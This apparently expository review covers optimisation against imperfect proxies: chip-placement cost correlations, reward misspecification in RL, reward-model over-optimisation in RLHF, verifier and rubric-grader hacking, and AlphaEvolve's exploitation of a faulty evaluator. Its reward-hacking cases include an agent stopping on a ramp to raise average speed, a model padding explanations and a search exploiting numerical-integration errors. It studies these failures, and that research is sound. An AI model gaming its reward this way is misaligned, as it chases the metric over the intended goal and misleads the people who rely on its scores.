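τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The 2023 study used Ariane at 45 nanometres, and the update used 30 from-scratch placements of Ariane at 7 nanometres.

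| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost, 2023 | Correlation with proxy cost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |

A correlation of 0.402 means that the placement with the lower proxy cost also has the shorter routed wire in about 70% of pairs. For total negative slack, the correlation is 0.09, so the placement with the lower proxy cost is better in about 55% of pairs. With 30 placements, chance alone could easily produce a correlation that small. Both studies left out placements with high proxy costs, which tends to lower a correlation.

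### The dispute over search and proxy

In November 2024, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov published a critique of the Nature paper in Communications of the ACM. He alleged irreproducible practices, cherry-picking and misreporting. He drew on the 2023 assessment and on an unpublished Google study that had also found that annealing performed better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny the allegations. They say that Nature investigated the concerns, found in their favour and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld the work.

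Several people in the dispute have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method. They say that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and held a senior post at Synopsys, which licenses competing software. Kahng is RePlAce's senior author.

Most of the reply's technical objections to the 2023 assessment concern the search, but two concern the proxy.

| Objection to the 2023 assessment | Concerns | Change in the 2025 update |
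|---|---|---|
| The policy had no pre-training | Search | Fine-tuned Google's released weights |
| It had 26 processes collecting experience, against Google's 512, and half the GPUs | Search | Raised the 26 to 256 and kept 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped before it converged | Search | Doubled the training iterations to 400 and repeated failed runs |
| The 45- and 12-nanometre designs may need different density and congestion weights | Proxy | Added 7-nanometre designs |
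| The correlation came from one design and only from costs below 0.9 | Proxy | Used a 7-nanometre version of that design and raised the limit to 1.0 |

The update addresses most of the objections about search. Cheng and colleagues still used fewer collecting processes than Google, but they cite a paper by Google researchers to argue that more would mainly shorten training. When they trained from scratch on Google's public test case, they also reached a lower cost than Google had published, which suggests they ran the method correctly.

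Researchers disagree about the value of pre-training. Goldie and colleagues report that a policy trained from scratch on Ariane needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. Cheng and colleagues found that both took about the same time on their versions of Ariane. When they pre-trained a policy themselves, on altered copies of the same design, it ended up worse than the one that started from Google's weights. On MemPoolGroup, pre-training failed to converge with five or more altered copies.

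Google's method can use a rough placement from commercial software when it groups the standard cells. The 2023 study found that this shortened the routed wire by up to 10%, but the update found no such benefit on 7-nanometre Ariane, and Goldie and colleagues found none on a TPU block.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 correlations for the proxy are weak but positive for every measure except area, which they treat as a fixed limit. They add that machine-learning proxies often correlate only weakly with their targets, and give next-word prediction in language models as an example. They also cite AutoDMP, a placer with similar cost terms whose developers found a correlation with final measures. The update weakens the argument about old technology, because the correlation with timing was still close to zero at 7 nanometres. If the proxy barely ranks placements by timing, a stronger search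 can do little to improve timing.

Google's use of the method is the strongest evidence in its favour. In May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final measures without knowing which method had produced them. The policy beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. Google has since used the policy's layouts in three further generations of TPU. These results concern the intended objective, on the kind of chip the method was built for, but outsiders cannot examine them, and they do not show whether the winning layouts also had the lowest proxy costs.

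### Six placers in one design flow

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether placers that score best on intermediate measures also score best on final ones. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits and uses the open-source design software OpenROAD for every later step. Twelve of the circuits have no macros, so the comparison of macro placers covers at most eight.

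Only two of the six placers, MaskPlace and ChiPFormer, use trained policies. The others search with annealing, evolution or gradients. The table gives averages relative to OpenROAD's own placer and is ordered by the estimated wire length of the whole circuit.

| Placer | HPWL, macros only | HPWL, whole circuit | Routed wire | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.892 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.540 |
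| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 0.974 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.025 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 0.976 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.355 |
| OpenROAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.027 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 0.995 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.044 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.311 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.119 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 0.978 |

AutoDMP has the shortest wires but the worst total negative slack, while MaskPlace has the longest wires and the best slack. WireMask-EA has the shortest wire length between macros, which many recent placers minimise because they can compute it as soon as the macros are in place, but its routed wires are about 10% longer than OpenROAD's. Wang and colleagues found that the macro-only measure correlates weakly with routed wire length, while HPWL for the whole circuit correlates strongly with it. Routed wire length correlates weakly with both measures of timing.

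On the processor design ariane133, AutoDMP's routed wires were 17% shorter than OpenROAD's and its layout used less power and area, but its timing was worse, with a total negative slack more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that the software added fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires, when it repaired the timing. This saved power and area but left the critical paths slow. Minimising total wire length can also lengthen the few wires that timing depends on.

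The averages come without any measure of spread, and Google's policy is not among the six placers tested. *PPAPlace* (Chen, 2026) summarises the benchmark as showing that all six made performance, power and area worse than the baseline. ChiPBench's own table is more mixed, since MaskPlace and WireMask-EA have slightly less total negative slack than OpenROAD, and ChiPFormer's layouts are about 2% smaller.

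Shorter wires sometimes coincide with better timing. *MacroAgent* (2026) concerns legalisation, the step that moves macros slightly to remove overlaps. Its method leaves less dead space between macros than DREAMPlace does. After routing in commercial software, the wires were shorter and total negative slack was 68.3% better on average. Removing detours throughout the layout probably shortens the critical wires too.

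### Placers that use final measures

Many placers still minimise wire length. *DiversePlace* (2026) gives the usual reason, that routed wire length and final measures take too long to compute during reinforcement learning. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to propose placements, also minimises HPWL. It notes that many academic test designs lack the files needed to calculate timing and power, but says its search could use these measures as extra scores where they are available.

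A remedy that takes less computation is to include some timing information in the search. *Re2MaP* (2025) gives more weight to connections that matter for timing and power when it groups the standard cells. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts, because quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and the space around each macro. The BlackParrot results support learning from such layouts, which contain information about the goal that the proxy leaves out. The expert's layout had good timing despite its high proxy cost.

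Chen trains a neural network to predict the routed design's performance, power and area from a placement. The network is differentiable, so a placer can follow its gradients, either during the main search or to adjust a finished layout. To choose the training data, Chen compared measurements from four stages of the design process on ten circuits. HPWL and timing estimates made before routing predicted the final timing ranking poorly. Estimates after global routing, which plans each wire's approximate path, offered the best balance between accuracy and computing time. Like the machine-learned potentials for atoms, a learned predictor can have false minima, so the layouts it scores best still need a full routing run.

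*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) evaluates layouts using the routed result itself. It proposes changes to the macros' positions and orientations, runs the remaining steps with fixed settings and checks the timing and design rules. On a design called bp_be, its five candidate layouts differed by less than 1% in area and 4.2% in power, but by a factor of 2.9 in total negative slack. Four of the five had better timing than RTL-MP, the strongest classical placer on that design. On a wider canvas, none of its changes to bp_be passed both checks, so it kept the original plan.

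Moving macros cannot fix every timing problem, even when the optimiser uses the final measures directly. In another design, swerv_wrapper, the slowest paths run between groups of standard cells. Macro placement can affect those paths only indirectly, by changing the shape of the space left for the cells.

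## Reinforcement learning against a misspecified reward

Two chip placers usually differ in search rule, starting point and computing budget, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stronger optimisation on timing. Reinforcement learning researchers have run cleaner experiments, in which they keep a misspecified objective fixed, vary only the optimisation strength and measure the intended objective. The optimiser is either an ordinary training procedure that adjusts a policy or a sampling procedure that draws many outputs from a trained model and keeps one, rather than a meta-trained update rule. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so over-optimisation here means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

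### More capable agents in a traffic simulator

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published a study of this kind in 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar. For each, they wrote a true reward and some proxies that a designer might choose instead. Some proxies had the right terms in the wrong proportions, some replaced a quantity with a related one, such as commute time with speed, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

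They then made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions and less noisy observations. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the less capable ones.

In one traffic simulation, a policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of human-like drivers. The true reward favours a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. Policies with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows the more numerous cars on the highway and so lowers the average speed.

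A simplified calculation shows why stopping raises the average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven slow to 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stops, the other ten drive at 25 and the average is 250/11, or 22.7. Over a kilometre, merging gives every car a trip of 50 seconds. Stopping gives ten cars a trip of 40 seconds, but the average commute is longer if the stopped car's trip takes more than 150 seconds.

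Speed is still a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the proxy and true rewards while a standard model of human driving controlled the cars. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes, so a designer who checked the proxy on normal traffic would have approved it. After reinforcement learning optimised speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward was lower than under the human-like driving.

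Pan and co-workers call some of these changes phase transitions. At a certain level of capability the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply, so results from weaker agents give little warning. One plausible reason in the traffic case is that nothing halfway between merging and stopping pays well. If the car merges hesitantly at 10 metres per second and the others queue behind it, the average speed falls to 10. The proxy would then have two peaks with a valley between them, and a weak optimiser that settled on merging would have made a search error that happened to protect the commuters. (The same study proposes a test for detecting such policies.)

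### Gold and proxy reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment on language models, where the usual proxy is a reward model. Developers make a reward model by showing people pairs of answers to the same prompt, asking which is better and training a network to predict the choice. They then train the language model to give answers that this network scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

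Collecting human ratings at every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

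The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the model's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm called PPO changes the weights step by step to raise the proxy score.

They measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

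KL = average, over answers y drawn from the new policy π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gave. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 6 and 60,000 give about 10. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score R to zero at the start. These two curves fitted their results:

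- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

### Where the gold score peaks

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

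The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration rather than fitted values.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The decline is slow as n increases, because the distance grows only with the square root of log n. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, so 24 million samples would give the best result instead of no gain.

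Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still fitted. The formula therefore predicted the later results, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts behave much less regularly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000, it was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold model is a usable stand-in for human raters in this experiment, but a lower gold score does not necessarily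 mean that people would like an answer less.

### Two optimisers at the same distance

As d increases, best-of-n improves faster than reinforcement learning and reaches its peak at a smaller d. Part of the reason is that best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model would give, while reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that affect neither reward. Those changes increase the KL divergence without adding to the optimisation.

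Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimisers. The two methods' curves were much more alike when compared at equal proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. A designer who judged the methods only by KL would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about which is safer.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

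Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the proxies, and β fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak of that curve is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with R = βd

so even a modest fall in β lets the search go much further before the gold score declines. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but showing a proxy the same comparisons four times gave no improvement.

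The size of the policy mattered less. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Larger networks did more harm in the traffic experiment because they could carry out a strategy that smaller ones missed, whereas both of these policies could already write fluent answers, and the reward model determined which ones scored well. Because they tested only two policy sizes, Gao and colleagues could also have missed an abrupt change at a larger scale.

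Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question of data with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as

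a + b √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M), and slightly better when Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

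Aouad and colleagues also recommend letting the KL budget grow with log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to M. A team that doubles its sampling without collecting more preferences moves closer to the decline. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning without training a policy.

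Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers as the true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve did. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

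Developers see the same pattern outside controlled experiments. The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how it recurs in training runs, where the reward keeps rising while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. The outputs may be long and confident without being more helpful, or repeat rare words that the reward model happens to score highly.

### Staying close to the starting policy

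The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

penalised reward = proxy reward − λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is λ times the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping. At equal KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

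Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty measures the wrong distance. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of single actions, but a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. A car that brakes slightly more often may end up with a long queue behind it. They instead compare how much time the two policies spend in each situation, using the χ² divergence:

χ² = average, over situations the starting policy visits, of (new share of time / old share of time)² − 1

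Squaring the ratio heavily penalises visits to situations that were rare under the old policy. Suppose a new policy spends 10% of its time in situations that took up 0.1% of the old policy's time. The KL divergence between the two is about 0.37 and the χ² divergence about 9.8. If those situations had taken up only 0.01%, KL would be about 0.60 and χ² about 100. The designer has the least evidence that the proxy is right in rare situations, so a steep penalty there makes sense.

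Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties for departing from the starting policy in traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and RLHF. In all four, penalising the difference in situations gave a higher true reward than penalising the difference in actions. In some environments, they struggled to find any strength for the action penalty that prevented the harm and still allowed a meaningful improvement. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the choice of λ than the KL version. But every such penalty relies on the starting policy behaving reasonably, and also discourages good strategies that the starting policy never used.

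### Repairing the reward during optimisation

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starts. If an answer scores highly only because of one model's error, the others may score it lower. The optimiser can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty based on how much the scores vary. In best-of-n experiments, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no over-optimisation with either rule. Preventing it with PPO also required a small KL penalty.

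Several reward models take up a lot of memory, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble in which three small output layers share one network of 1.3 billion parameters. The gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, but with the shared network it held up about as well as with three complete models. Ensembles still can't correct an error that all their members have learned from the same data. The machine-learned potentials that predicted the same false crystal of silver perchlorate had this problem too.

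Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the optimised policy's own answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again, so that the proxy learns about the answers that exploited it. This resembles recalculating new atomic structures with DFT during a search. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would raise the final gold score by

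β d log k

The second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and for most versions the gains diminished after the third, broadly as the formula suggests. Every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was also more robust, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

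### Rewards checked by a program

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs tests. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such rewards as free of the weaknesses of learned reward models, which may favour answers that are merely polite or long.

That report trained a model for much longer than usual on tasks of this kind. It periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, which lets the model move further from its original behaviour than a penalty against a fixed reference would.

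In *BroRL* (2025), stronger optimisation did no apparent harm. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. They had the model write hundreds of attempts at each problem instead of adding steps, and its results on a range of benchmarks began to rise again. The reward was close to the goal, so the earlier plateau was at least partly a search error.

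*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited improvements from this method shrank or disappeared when the trained and untrained models had the same number of attempts and the test problems had not leaked into the training data. Training can also turn "I don't know" into a confident guess, which raises the number of correct answers but makes the model less reliable. The paper still concludes that the method works.

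Even an exact checker rewards a model only on the problems in training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model for programs that passed Dafny, a tool that proves whether code meets its written specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. After that, the training reward kept improving without a matching improvement in the held-out reward, which the paper interprets as overfitting. The paper also states that the higher reward does not by itself establish a better ability to verify programs.

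Checkers can also accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the two quantities involved:

acceptance rate = share correct + share wrong but accepted

If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of answers that are correct falls from 50% to 45%, the reward has increased even though the answers have become worse.

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use another language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared one such grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a panel of reference graders. Among the criteria for which the model being trained newly gained credit, the share the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The scores the panel gave still improved somewhat before levelling off, so the later training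 was mostly wasted rather than harmful. A stronger grader reduced the share of false credit but did not eliminate it.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can work out which ones really mattered. The true score combines precision P, the share of named features that mattered, with recall R, the share of a sufficient reason that the model named:

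F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact score, and trained copies of it on flawed versions of the score. The table gives results on rules that none of the models had been trained on.

| Reward used in training | Score by that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
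| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The sufficiency reward measures whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so naming extra ones never lowers it. The model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation named eight features when three mattered, which gives a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F₁ of about 0.55. The recall reward also doesn't penalise extra features, and it led to the same padding.

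The decision-only reward failed for a different reason. The training method learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and almost every answer already had the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps there was nothing to learn from, so the true score barely changed.

Two other flaws did no harm. One reward did not distinguish between certain related features, yet the true score still rose to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. Training with a language model as judge worked about as well as training on the exact score. Both flaws rarely made a worse explanation score above a better one, so the optimiser had little to exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with other models and settings, training on the sufficiency reward did worse than training on the exact score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of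 them. The shortfall varied too much between runs to predict.

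## Language models that search for programs and mathematical constructions

A language model can also act as an optimiser while its weights stay fixed. An automatic evaluator, usually an ordinary program, scores the model's answers, and the scored answers go back into the prompt for its next attempt. Mathematicians and engineers have found record constructions and faster code this way, but also solutions that scored well only because the evaluator had a fault.

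### From OPRO to AlphaEvolve

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced the basic loop as Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO. The prompt describes the task in ordinary language and lists earlier solutions with their values. The model proposes new solutions, a scorer evaluates them, and they join the list for the next step. In the notation used for learned optimisers,

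x(t+1) ~ p( · | task, earlier solutions and their scores; θ )

where "~" means "is a random draw from" and θ stands for the model's weights. Yang and colleagues tried the loop on linear regression and on finding short routes through a set of cities. Their main use for it was to search for better prompts. The best instructions it found beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

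OPRO is a learned optimiser only in the looser sense. Its θ comes from general training on text and code and, unlike the θ of Learn2Hop or VeLO, was not scored by the cost that optimisation runs reached.

*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that OPRO is weak on continuous numerical problems and that small models use a long history of attempts poorly. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) examines the method's limits with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes failures to identify the structure of the problem from errors in carrying out the steps.

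Errors of execution matter less if the model writes a program and a computer runs it. Google DeepMind took this route with FunSearch in 2023, which found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. FunSearch evolved one short Python function and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), evolves whole files of code in any language and needs only thousands of samples, from stronger models. It works as follows:

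1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that returns a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs each version within a fixed time limit and scores it.
5. The system stores the programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

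In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They use a graph problem to explain why searching for programs helps. The task is to connect 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. A classical local search adds and removes single edges and can get stuck at one of many irregular graphs. The best graph is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, while few of the irregular graphs have a short description.

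A call to a language model is slow, however, and a classical search can test many thousands of graphs in the same time. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly had AlphaEvolve write classical search programs. Each program has, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can then lead to a search through millions of candidates.

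### New records and known answers

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on it for 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) needed when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

The table lists some later results from Georgiev and colleagues. Each row concerns a mathematical constant, and any valid construction proves a bound on that constant.

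| Problem | Better is | Best from other work | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.901564 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Uncertainty principle | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
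| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | Higher | 1.5675 (exact) | 1.508 |

The last row shows the search error directly, because mathematicians have proved the exact answer. AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 on its own and about 1.533 with hints from the literature.

Hints also mattered for difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The earlier record was a set of 128 numbers whose differences cover 1 to 6,166, giving a ratio of 128²/6,166 = 2.6571. AlphaEvolve beat this record only after the researchers showed it code for a known family of such sets.

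Classical optimisers beat AlphaEvolve in some comparisons on the autocorrelation inequalities but not in others. AlphaEvolve first raised the lower bound on the second constant from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. In a longer run, AlphaEvolve also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces. On the first inequality, Damek Davis tried several other optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result. Georgiev and colleagues still think that human experts could have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods, and they attribute much of the benefit to the time saved.

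### Repeated sampling and classical tuning

Setting a record with an evolutionary loop doesn't show that the loop was necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling is best-of-n sampling applied to whole programs. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, without favouring the ones with better scores, and asks for another batch. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same family of models and the same prompts.

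| Problem | Better is | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
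| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

On three further problems, the methods' results were equal or nearly equal. Across all nine problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. The AlphaEvolve column comes from its 2025 white paper, and its budget is unknown but probably much larger, so the comparison isn't fair. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so the ranking on any single problem is uncertain.

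Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and co-workers, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple loop competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), however, offers evidence for more elaborate design. It reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems under matched budgets.

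How people set up the problem often matters more than the search method. For the uncertainty principle, every method in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison reached 0.3521, then 0.3482 after they widened the class of functions and made it easier to optimise. Georgiev and colleagues similarly lowered AlphaEvolve's result from 0.3521 to 0.3216 by using a different family of polynomials. Prompts matter too, as ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with expert hints about circle packing, but in only one of three without them.

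Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tested how much of the progress within a run is only the adjustment of numbers in the code. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each. From some of the mathematical runs they took a program written partway through, left its structure alone and tuned its numerical settings by Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that uses a statistical model of past scores to choose the next trial. They define

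tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning one program

A large positive gap would mean that later changes to the program's structure had improved the score beyond what tuning achieved. Tuning with only 24 evaluations matched or beat the full run's final score for 13 of the 15 programs compared. On one geometric problem, the full run scored 0.521 and tuning scored 0.886, a gap of −0.365.

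The language model still contributed, because it wrote the programs that the classical method tuned. This suggests a division of labour in which the model proposes a structure and a classical optimiser sets the numbers. The runs were also wasteful, since about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

### High scores from faulty evaluators

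Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the problem's setup. Their first attempt in the project is the clearest case. They wanted a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

(smallest value, over shifts t from 0 to 1, of ∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had proved that the value cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores, and the attempt produced no valid improvement.

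The error came from the numerical integration. A computer estimates an integral from the function's values at finitely many points. On an interval of length 1, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would have an estimated integral of 1, although its true integral is 0. Ordinary smooth functions rarely expose this error, but a search over arbitrary functions can. Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate exactly.

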